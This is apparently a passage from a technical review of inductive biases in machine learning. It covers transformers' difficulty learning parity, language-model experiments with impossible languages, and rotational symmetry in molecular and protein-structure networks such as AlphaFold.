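### Why the right settings are fragile

To answer with confidence, a transformer has to amplify the tiny effect of each bit. Very large weights can do this, and so can layer normalisation, a standard step that divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the division magnifies differences a thousandfold.

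Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer needs such amplification to compute parity on long strings, and that the amount it needs grows roughly with the square root of the length. Computing majority requires no such growth on average.

The amplification makes the solution fragile. A spread of 0.001 requires the numbers at a position to be almost exactly equal. If a small random change in the parameters raises the spread to 0.02, the division magnifies differences only fiftyfold, and single bits no longer change the answer. Hahn and Rofin's main theorem makes this precise for transformers that answer +1 or −1. When one nudges the parameters at random, the mean squared change in the output is at least

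average sensitivity / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. The theorem holds in the limit of long strings, however small the nudge. For parity the ratio is 1, which is the error a model would make if it answered 0 to everything. For majority, the ratio falls towards zero as strings get longer.

Hahn and Rofin explain why training drifts towards insensitive functions by pointing out that it tends to end in flat regions, where neighbouring settings fit the data about equally well. A less sensitive function that fits the training examples can have a flat region around it, but parity on long strings cannot. This explanation is the least secure part of the argument, because they proved a fact about the landscape of settings, not about how training moves through it.

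Their experiments support the explanation at short lengths. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, discarded the runs that failed to learn the rule, and measured how much the output changed when they added small random numbers to the parameters. For parity, this fragility rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and was close to the theoretical value of 1 by 30 bits. It rose by 0.0018 per bit for majority and by 0.00006 for the first-bit rule. Training did sometimes succeed on parity, and in 39 successful runs at 25 bits, the error fell suddenly to zero just as fragility rose sharply.

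In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin generated random rules for the 1,024 strings of ten bits and trained transformers on the answers for 128, 256 or 512 of the strings. Each transformer's answers for all the strings formed a less sensitive rule than the true one, and the fewer examples it had seen, the less sensitive its rule was. They then trained new transformers on the complete table of answers for each rule, true or learned. The solutions for the true rules were more fragile than those for the rules the first transformers had learned.

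### How rare are the right settings?

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) extended the theory from average sensitivity to individual strings. They proved that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly has, at every sufficiently large length, some strings for which flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings. The parameter settings that compute parity at all lengths therefore make up exactly 0% of the parameter space.

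The bird-watcher who gave the true law a prior of zero could still predict well, because neighbouring hypotheses led to almost the same forecasts. Parity is different because, on long strings, parameter settings close to a correct one give very different answers.

Still, a share of zero in the limit does not determine what happens at a particular length. The theorem also covers the first-bit rule, which transformers learn easily. When Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of 100 bits, all the models trained on the first-bit and majority rules learned them perfectly, but those trained on parity did not reach the right pattern of sensitivity.

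The same work qualifies the claim that transformers can express parity. Software normally adds a small constant to the divisor in layer normalisation to prevent division by zero, and this limits the amplification. With the constant in place, no fixed transformer can keep a minimum level of confidence as strings grow longer, even for majority. A transformer can express parity at a given length, but whether a single transformer can express it at all lengths depends on whether its answers must be confident.

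### One bit of memory

A recurrent network reads a string from left to right and updates an internal state after each symbol. Parity needs only one bit of state, which the network flips when it reads a 1 and leaves unchanged when it reads a 0. The same update works at any length, so a network that has learned it on short strings can apply it to long ones. Hahn and Rofin cite experiments from 2020 in which recurrent networks learned parity easily and remained correct on longer strings.

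A transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers and doesn't keep a running state as a recurrent network does. Parity, which is a short rule for a recurrent network, is therefore awkward for a transformer, although both can express it at any given length.

The recurrent network's advantage does not extend to all simple rules. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on rules that depend on only a few bits of a longer string. They made 10% of the training labels wrong. The transformers learned the underlying rules almost perfectly, while the LSTMs also fitted the wrong labels and did badly on new strings. A rule that also reproduces scattered errors has to be more sensitive than the true one, so a preference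 for insensitive rules helps a model avoid fitting the errors.

Errors in the input bits have a more mixed effect. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, computed each label from the correct string, then randomly flipped some of its bits before showing it to the model. For majority votes among three or five bits of a longer string, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest noise. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did.

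For parity and majority (with an odd number of voters), the true rule is also the best rule for predicting labels from the corrupted bits, but for most rules this isn't so. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25% chance of being flipped. Even when a learner sees 111, the chance that all three bits were originally 1 is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the best prediction is always "no". A learner that minimises its error on such data will move away from the true rule.

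In 3,200 experiments with random rules that depended on five to eight bits, the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on corrupted strings but mostly failed to learn the true rule. Peters and colleagues then chose a rule for which a much less sensitive alternative predicted the corrupted data about equally well, and the transformers learned the alternative. When the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, transformers could find the true rule, but only if the reward was about the right strength.

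### Writing out the steps

A transformer can have the recurrent network's one bit of memory if it writes the bit down. In place of a single answer for 1011, it produces the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on:

| Step | Previous parity | Next bit | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (nothing read yet) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last running parity is the answer, with 1 meaning odd. Each step depends on two bits, so its sensitivity is 2 regardless of the string's length. The whole computation is as sensitive as before, but no single pass through the network has to be that sensitive. Hahn and Rofin trained a small transformer to produce these running parities and found that its fragility stayed low and showed no clear increase for strings of up to about 300 bits.

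*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the error of an idealised learner that finds flat solutions with small weights. The limit grows in proportion to the length of the string with written steps, and exponentially without them. A high upper limit does not prove that the error must be large. But when the paper's small transformers were trained without written steps, training converged only on parity components of up to five bits, and five bits took many times longer than smaller components.

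*Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) arranges the steps as a tree of two-bit parities instead of running them from left to right. For 1011, the pairs 10 and 11 have parities 1 and 0, and the parity of those two results is 1. A tree over 1,024 bits has only ten levels. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, under a simplified training procedure, a transformer can learn such a tree from written steps and then compute the steps internally as the trainer removes them in stages. Each layer learns to compute one level, and the finished model answers without writing any steps. With enough layers and staged training, a transformer can therefore compute parity without a scratchpad, at least over a limited number of bits.

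Transformers thus struggle with parity because it is hard to learn, and longer inputs make it harder. At 25 bits, training sometimes succeeds after a delay. At 100 bits, training on 10,000 examples failed, and the theory gives no reason to expect that more examples of the same kind would make the correct settings less fragile.

A scratchpad removes the obstacle for parity, but in all this work the researchers already knew the rule and supplied the correct intermediate results during training. A learner facing an unknown rule would first have to discover which intermediate results to write down. If the only feedback is whether the final answer is right, a nearly correct set of steps may again score no better than guessing.

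## Artificial languages that no human speaks

No known human language uses certain simple rules, such as forming a question by moving the third word of a sentence to the front. The linguist Noam Chomsky explains the absence of such rules by an inborn "universal grammar", an inductive bias that excludes most conceivable languages and lets children learn the remaining ones quickly. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that language models have no comparable limits. They described the models as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and claimed that the models learn both kinds of language with equal ease. If they are right, we can learn nothing about human language from a model's success with English, since the same model would have succeeded with almost any other language.

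The essay relied on a single 2020 experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on text with unnatural changes, such as partly reversed sentences. The networks still learned to match verbs with singular and plural subjects.

### What linguists mean by "impossible"

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, goes through the standard argument about English questions. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", which moves the third word. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", the eighth word moves and the earlier "will" stays where it is, so no fixed position works for every sentence. The rule depends on phrases, or constituents: the "will" that moves is the one outside the constituent "the dog that will chase the cat". Linguists know of many rules that depend on constituents,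 but of none in any natural language that works only by counting words.

There is little direct evidence about what people cannot learn, because nobody could ethically raise a child on an impossible language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) recounts one of the earliest tests, in which researchers tried to teach an invented language with impossible rules to one man with an exceptional gift for languages. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues scanned adults' brains and found that possible and impossible rules engaged different regions. But Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that Musso's participants learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. Hunter answers that adults may solve such a task with other mental abilities, as they would a puzzle. A weaker version of Chomsky's idea is only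 that people have a strong bias against such languages.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) started the current debate in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by building impossible languages out of English text. Here is one sentence with three of their changes. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf", so the first two changes scatter those tokens.

| Language | Sentence |
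|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Shuffled, with one fixed order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Reversed | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb ending replaced by a marker four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

The marker S stands for a singular verb, and P for a plural one.

### GPT-2 on impossible English

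Kallini and colleagues trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language, using a collection of about 100 million words that approximates what a child hears and reads. They scored the models by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 20 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The language that shuffles the tokens of each sentence into a new random order had the highest. The languages that apply the same shuffle to all sentences of the same length came next, followed by those that shuffle tokens within small windows of ten, five or three. Reversed English and the languages with counted markers were only slightly harder than comparable versions of English.

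The result for random order is weak evidence about the models. A sentence of nine different tokens can be arranged in 362,880 orders, so picking one at random adds up to 18.5 bits of unpredictability. That is about two bits per token, enough to quadruple the perplexity, and no learner could avoid it. The fixed shuffles are more informative because they are reversible. Someone who knew all the orders could in principle predict the shuffled text as well as the original English, yet GPT-2 did clearly worse on the shuffled text.

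To study counting, the group compared the delayed marker with one placed directly after the verb ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf"). They measured surprisal, the −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a token. Surprisal at the marker was lowest when it directly followed the verb, higher when it came four tokens later, and highest when it came four words later. The models still learned to expect the delayed markers in the right places.

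The group then looked at how the models kept track of number. They ran a model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of its internal activations with those from the plural version, and checked whether the model predicted P. All the models had learned the same mechanism, which carries the number from the subject's position to the position just before the marker. This mechanism was almost fully reliable after about 1,500 training steps when the marker was next to the verb, but took longer to develop in the models with counted markers.

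### Slower, or not at all?

The 2023 essay's claim that models learn with "equal ease" is about speed, so it needs different evidence from the claim that they are "unlimited" in what they can learn, which is about whether they learn at all.

The first claim is false for GPT-2, at least on shuffled English. The second is better supported for these particular languages, since GPT-2 made progress on every language that had a rule to find. Each model trained on a fixed shuffle also predicted its own shuffle better than the others, so it had learned something about the order. These models were still doing much worse than models trained on English when training stopped, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have caught up. As a general claim, "unlimited" is wrong, because transformers in practice fail at parity on long strings.

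Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think language models' successes at learning impossible languages matter more than their difficulties. GPT-2 learned several such languages almost as easily as English, whereas people supposedly cannot learn them. Bowers and Mitchell consider the difficult cases unremarkable because a random order has no structure to learn and a fixed shuffle is in effect many languages, one for each sentence length. They add that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that every learner does badly on something, and that models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do.

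Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible variant in the 2024 study was harder to learn than English. They think linguists can learn from a model that isn't limited to human languages. Such a model shows that a learner can acquire language with soft preferences, many of which also help with other tasks, so the biases children need may also be soft.

The two sides largely agree about the data. The difference in difficulty is small for reversed and counted languages, and GPT-2 has nothing resembling a prohibition on learning them. But the pattern of difficulty is still a finding, because the no-free-lunch theorem does not predict which languages will be hard.

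A further question is whether slow learning could explain why a structure is missing from the world's languages. A mild bias might be enough if small differences in learning grow as a language passes from one generation to the next. Hunter stresses that Chomsky's tradition makes a stronger claim, that no child would ever develop a counting language.

### A preference for nearby information

Kallini and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's bias comes from information locality. In natural text, words that help predict each other tend to be close together. For example, "he" and "cleans" agree in number and are neighbors. They are still neighbors in the reversed sentence above, but six tokens separate them in the shuffled one.

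Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They calculated how uncertain the next token is for a reader who remembers only the last m − 1 tokens:

H = −Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log P(y | c)

Here c ranges over all contexts of m − 1 tokens and y over the possible next tokens. Reversible changes to a text leave its total unpredictability the same, but they can move the useful clues out of this short window. With two remembered tokens (m = 3), the values for a set of newspaper texts were:

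| Version of the text | Local uncertainty |
|---|---|
| English | 4.27 |
| Reversed | 4.39 |
| Shuffled within windows of three tokens | 5.05 |
| Shuffled within windows of seven tokens | 5.36 |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 5.73 |

This order closely matches how hard similar languages were for GPT-2. Someya and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on 124 versions of the text. Local uncertainty, measured with three remembered tokens, accounted for about 92% of the variation in how well either type of network predicted new text. The same trend appeared in 225 artificial languages generated with random automata, which are simple machines that move between states and emit a symbol at each move. These results are correlations, and the group says it has not identified the mechanism.

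The preference does not depend on attention, since LSTMs have it too. Kallini and colleagues attribute it to training on next-token prediction. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) studies transformers trained to predict the last token of four-token sequences generated by random grammars. When the grammar was dense in rules, the models first reached the best performance possible from the third token alone, and only later the best possible from all three preceding tokens. In this setting, the models took longer to learn from more distant tokens but still learned from them.

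Kallini and colleagues' main results held even when they removed position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text and so might seem to explain how transformers treat word order. A model without these encodings can still recover the order, because each position has access only to the tokens before it. Tokenisation does matter for counting. GPT-2 works in tokens, so "four tokens later" is a simpler rule for it than "four words later", although nobody would expect this to be true for a person. Among natural languages, *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) links differences in how easily models learn word orders to vocabulary.

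Linguists attribute locality in human language to people's limited memory. Kallini and Potts (2025) observe in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that many current models have effectively perfect memory over long stretches of text, and suggest weakening it to make the models' preferences more like those of humans.

*Language Re-generation* (2026) goes further and treats information locality as a test of whether a language is humanly possible. But reversed English is almost as local as English, and linguists regard it as impossible, partly because it disrupts the way pronouns refer back to earlier words. Locality explains much of what makes a language hard for GPT-2 to learn, but it can't be the only thing that separates human languages from others.

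### Conflicting results in other languages

Kallini and colleagues tested only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that all the models saw the same content. In 11 of the languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed variant at every point they checked. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighboring tokens made the text very slightly easier to predict, but the difference could be due to chance. In French, Italian and Portuguese, some differences faded later in training, as one would expect if the changes to the text delayed learning.

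The separation disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared across languages. GPT-2 had a lower perplexity on English shuffled in windows of three tokens than on ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic. So GPT-2 usually does better on a language than on a damaged copy of it, but its perplexity does not separate human languages from non-human ones in general.

The group also rearranged noun phrases into orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity was slightly lower than for the real languages. Yang and colleagues suspect this was because their program imposed one strict order, while real languages allow exceptions, as in "a beautiful five days". Even English became easier to predict when forced into its own usual order. They therefore added another test, in which each model had to give a higher probability to a sentence in its own language's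 order than to the same sentence in the other order. In all four languages tested, models trained on the real language did this more reliably than models trained on either of two unattested orders. Perplexity depends on both how hard a rule is to learn and how much chance there is in the text, and here the unattested orders were harder to learn but left less to chance.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, obtained a very different result with nearly the same method. They applied six changes to each of nine languages, for 54 comparisons. The real language was easier in 28 of them, about what chance would give. Swapping neighboring tokens made the text harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal made it easier in seven.

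Part of the conflict comes from which changes were tested. One of the six swapped only the first and third tokens of each sentence, and two were reversals. These changes leave most neighboring tokens together, so a model that prefers nearby information should learn the changed language about as easily as the original. Another change placed the same marker three tokens after every verb, so the model did not have to remember whether the subject was singular or plural.

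This cannot explain everything, because Ziv and colleagues also shuffled sentences by length, which had clearly made learning harder in the earlier studies. In their experiments no change, including this one, made the language harder to learn in all nine cases. They list technical differences that might be responsible. They split text only at spaces, whereas the other groups used pretrained tokenisers that also split words into pieces. They also trained on Wikipedia and did not raise the learning rate gradually at the start. Kallini and colleagues had found the same ranking with three different lengths of this warm-up phase, so the tokeniser or the data is a likelier cause. Ziv and colleagues argue that if such details can reverse the result, learning curves are a poor explanation of why human languages are as they are. This criticism of the method is fair whichever result turns out to be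 typical.

Studies also disagree about how much reversing text impairs learning. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), small GPT-2 models ended with a loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.81 on reversed text, and 1.63 on a language with a parity-based rule for negation. These figures come from a single training run per language, so the more extensive studies, which found that reversal barely impaired learning, deserve more weight.

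*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects to any ranking of languages by how impossible they are. Linguists have no theory of what is impossible in human grammar, let alone of what makes one language more impossible than another, so a match between a model's perplexities and such a ranking proves little. The objection does not apply to comparisons between a real language and a single altered copy of it.

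### Counting or distance?

Hunter accepts the finding about counted markers but disputes its interpretation. The harder language placed its marker four words after the verb, while the easier one placed it right next to the verb. The languages therefore differ in distance as well as counting, and a preference for nearby information would produce the same result even if GPT-2 had no bias against counting. Both languages also keep all the other phrase-based rules of English, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those rules.

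He proposes comparing the counting rule with a rule that also moves the marker away from the verb, but by phrase. The marker could go at the end of the verb's object:

| Counting: four words after the verb | Phrases: after the object |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |

If GPT-2 learned the right-hand column more easily than the left at comparable distances, that would be evidence of a human-like bias. Building such a language requires a grammatical analysis of every sentence, which is hard to automate and sometimes controversial. Kallini and Potts welcome the proposal as future work. The counting result supports a preference for nearby information, but whether transformers favor rules based on phrases will remain unknown until someone runs the comparison.

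### Larger models that already know English

Most of these experiments used a model design from 2019. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, fine-tuned newer and larger models on the same kinds of impossible English. The table shows how much higher the models' perplexity was on impossible English than on comparable ordinary English. Qwen2.5 is a family of language models from Alibaba, and the sizes are parameter counts.

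| Change | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle by sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which lets them master any altered language that preserves the original meaning. They see this as support for Chomsky's view that models learn possible and impossible languages alike.

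The figures support a narrower conclusion. For the fixed shuffle and the counted marker, most of the improvement came between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, which differ in much more than size. The Qwen models had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and GPT-2 on at most 3 billion. A model that knows English well only has to learn how the altered text relates to English, which is more like an adult learning a code than a child learning a first language. Among the Qwen models, which had the same amount of earlier training, a 28-fold increase in size made a modest difference.

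The percentages also make the larger models look somewhat better, because their perplexity on English is so low. The fixed shuffle raised the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by about 15% relative to English for GPT-2 and 17% for the largest Qwen model. The increase from the counted marker did shrink, from about 9% for GPT-2 to 1% for the largest Qwen model.

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models on artificial data with a grammar-like structure before training them on language strengthened their preference for natural over impossible languages. Bowers and Mitchell doubt that such training can replace an inborn grammar, because an earlier attempt to give a network a universal grammar in this way did not, in their judgment, greatly reduce the amount of text it needed.

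## Symmetry built into models of molecules and proteins

Engineers can choose a network's assumptions and compare the results, whereas linguists have to infer what assumptions a child starts with. Molecules make a good test because we know from physics that one assumption about them is true: a molecule in empty space has the same energy whichever way it faces.

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way:

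f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the input and g is a transformation, such as a quarter turn. If f predicts the force on each atom of a water molecule, turning the molecule a quarter turn should turn every force by the same angle. The energy is a single number that should not change, so a function f that predicts it should be invariant, meaning that f(g·x) = f(x).

Engineers can design a network so that the equation holds for every setting of its parameters. Such a network needs each molecule in only one orientation in its training data, while an ordinary network has to learn how predictions change when the molecule turns. In the no-free-lunch example, a symmetry would reduce the number of possible yes/no functions on three-bit strings from 256 to 2⁶ = 64. If reading a string backwards never changes the answer, 100 must have the same answer as 001, and 110 the same as 011, so only six answers are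 free. A label for 011 then also gives the label for 110.

But the teacher in that example labelled 100 "yes" and 001 "no". None of the 64 functions fits both labels, so a learner limited to them could never find the right function, however many examples it saw.

### What a wrong symmetry costs

Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer for an image and for that image rotated by 180 degrees. If its test consists of pairs, each containing a 6 and the 9 made by rotating it, the classifier gets at least one image in every pair wrong. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50%, even with more training or a larger network.

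Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. An engineer can accidentally build a network that cannot distinguish them by giving it only the distances between atoms, which are the same in both forms. This reflection symmetry is correct for predicting energies, because the two forms have the same energy for practical purposes, but it is wrong for identifying the form.

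Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, proved general limits of this kind. They use the term "orbit" for a set of inputs that the symmetry turns into one another, such as an image and its half-turn. An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit, so it does best to choose the most probable label there and gets all the others wrong. When the number of orbits is finite, the limit is

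error ≥ Σ [ P(orbit) − P(most probable label in that orbit) ]

where the sum runs over all orbits. In one of their examples, there are four inputs in two orbits. The first orbit contains two inputs with different labels, which occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The inputs in the second orbit share a label. The error is therefore at least 30%.

An invariant network that predicts numbers must give the same number for every input in an orbit. Its best answer is the average of the true values, and its mean squared error is at least their variance. If the true values are 2 and 6 and occur equally often, the best answer is 4, which gives a mean squared error of 4. For a rotation-equivariant network, the lower bound is the variance of the true answers after they are rotated back to a common orientation.

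The limits predicted real errors well. On printed digits, a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections recognised 63% of 6s and 76% of 9s, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. It did better than the 50% limit, probably because a turned 9 differs from a 6 in some fonts. In another test, a robot had to either stack two objects or push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. A controller with built-in mirror symmetry cannot distinguish left from right, and its success rate closely followed the calculated limit as the share of pushing tasks rose.

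A symmetry can also turn real inputs into ones that never occur. A 4 rotated by 180 degrees is not a digit, so no example contradicts a network that treats it as a 4. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls this "extrinsic equivariance" and suggests that it may help. Wang and colleagues showed that it can also do harm, using four points in space that a linear classifier can separate by height alone. The mirror images of these points never occur in the data, but a classifier that has to treat points above and below a plane alike must ignore height and can get at most three of the four right.

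### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, a program from the company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids and from similar sequences in other organisms. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how its last stage, the structure module, builds in spatial symmetry. The module treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with its own position and orientation, and repeats these steps:

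1. It places several points around each amino acid, at positions defined relative to that amino acid.
2. It converts all the points to common coordinates and measures the distances between them. These distances help to determine how much attention each amino acid pays to the others.
3. It converts the collected information back into each amino acid's own coordinates.
4. It moves and turns each amino acid relative to its current position.

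Turning the whole protein doesn't change the distances or relative positions of its parts, so the predicted structure turns with it. Jumper and colleagues say that physical and geometric biases let the network learn far more efficiently from limited data. The data were limited because experimenters had determined the structures of only about 100,000 different proteins. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best program's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

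The correct handedness came mainly from the training objective, which compares predicted and true atom positions after lining up one amino acid at a time. No rotation can line up a left hand with a right hand, so a mirror-image structure scores badly.

AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a diffusion model. During training, the program rotates and shifts a known structure at random, adds noise to the coordinates of its atoms, and has the network predict the true coordinates. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. The diffusion model has no built-in equivariance and has to learn from the rotated examples, a method called data augmentation.

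Abramson and colleagues dropped the symmetry for practical reasons, not because it was false. They had found that removing most of the structure module's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly, and the module's description of amino acids was awkward to extend to other molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures more accurately than AlphaFold 2, but the two differ in so many ways that this does not show that dropping the symmetry helped. AlphaFold 3 also kept most of AlphaFold 2's processing of pairs of amino acids, which builds in the constraint that the distances among any three points must form a triangle.

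In a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness, even though its input included reference structures with the correct handedness. AlphaFold 3 dropped both built-in rotational symmetry and the special training penalties for chemically impossible structures. The missing penalties are the more likely cause. Missing symmetry cannot directly cause these errors, because no rotation changes a molecule's handedness.

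Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed more of the built-in geometry in *SimpleFold*. The program, developed at Apple, uses standard transformer blocks without the triangle operations and learns to handle rotation from randomly rotated examples. The table compares average scores on two sets of test proteins, where 1 means a perfect overall shape. Both SimpleFold and ESMFold, an earlier program with built-in geometry, replace AlphaFold 2's search for similar sequences with a language model trained on protein sequences.

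| Program | CAMEO22 test | Harder CASP14 test |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold (3 billion parameters) | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold roughly matches ESMFold, so good predictions do not require a symmetric architecture. However, almost all of SimpleFold's nearly nine million training structures were predictions from earlier programs, mainly AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. SimpleFold may therefore have learned from its data some of the geometry that its architecture leaves out. Other recent programs, such as Boltz-1 and Chai-1, follow AlphaFold 3's design and keep the triangle operations.

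### Can scale replace built-in symmetry?

Comparisons between AlphaFold versions cannot isolate the effect of symmetry. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to isolate it. The experiment used 400,000 simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Two networks had to predict an object's next position from its previous two. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was as similar as possible but had built-in equivariance to rotations, shifts and reflections.

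With practically unlimited data, the equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary one at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The ordinary network's error was proportional to the budget raised to the power −0.268, so halving that error would take about 13 times as much computation. The equivariant network's exponent was similar, so its advantage did not clearly change with scale.

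The gap widened with less data, but augmentation closed it. When the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes over a small dataset, with new random transformations on each pass, it used the data as efficiently as the equivariant transformer.

The experiment covered only one task, and its largest training run used about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of the time. Comparing networks by operation count also favors the equivariant network, because current hardware runs such networks less efficiently. If the equivariant network takes more than 13 times as long per operation as the other network, halving the error at equal computation no longer gives it an advantage in training time.

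*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. The study trained four kinds of network to predict energies and forces, using up to 34 million molecules.

| Network | Geometric information it processes | Exponent | Reduction in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, with no built-in symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
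| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns | 0.40 | 60% |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that engineers should not rely on a model to discover symmetry. But symmetry cannot explain the whole pattern, since the last three networks all have rotational symmetry built in and their exponents still range from 0.17 to 0.40. Making eSEN's directional patterns more detailed also improved its exponent, though even the simplest version had the symmetry. Richer geometric information must account for much of the gain.

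The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. It was not a transformer, because ordinary transformers became unstable when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh scaled them up for this task. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) did train an ordinary transformer on similar data, with a billion parameters and raw atomic coordinates as input. On some measures, its accuracy was competitive with eSEN's for the same amount of training computation.

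Their transformer also learned how much attention to give atoms at different distances. Specialised networks often ignore atoms beyond a fixed distance, an assumption of locality that also matters in predicting planetary orbits. The transformer's attention dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where engineers usually set the limit, but in sparse regions its later layers attended to more distant atoms. Kreiman and colleagues then invented worlds in which the energy of two atoms at a distance r was 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. Small transformers trained on each world developed attention that fell off with distance at close to the same rate as the energy, and the match improved with more data and larger models. The weak built-in bias thus let the same design adapt to different laws.

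### How well do ordinary networks learn rotation?

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured this directly. They turn a molecule at random, let the network make its prediction, and turn the prediction back. A perfectly equivariant network gives the same result every time. For any other network, the squared error splits into two parts:

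average squared error = (average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions

Suppose the true value is 13 and the network predicts 9 in one orientation and 11 in another. The squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The average prediction is 10, which has a squared error of 9. The remaining 1 is the variance between the two orientations, so imperfect symmetry accounts for 10% of the error.

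In three molecular tasks, this share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For force prediction it fell to about 0.1%, even when the network had only 500 training examples. The share later rose again in some cases. In a model that generates protein structures, it was still about 6% at one stage of generation after a million training steps. The networks learned the symmetry much more easily than the chemistry. Since equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, Shen and colleagues suggest that ordinary ones may reach a lower error in the same computing time.

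The two groups measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the halved error that Brehmer and colleagues found. Shen and colleagues calculated how much averaging a trained network's predictions over all orientations would reduce its error. A network with the symmetry built in might also learn the rest of the task faster, but their measure would not include that benefit.

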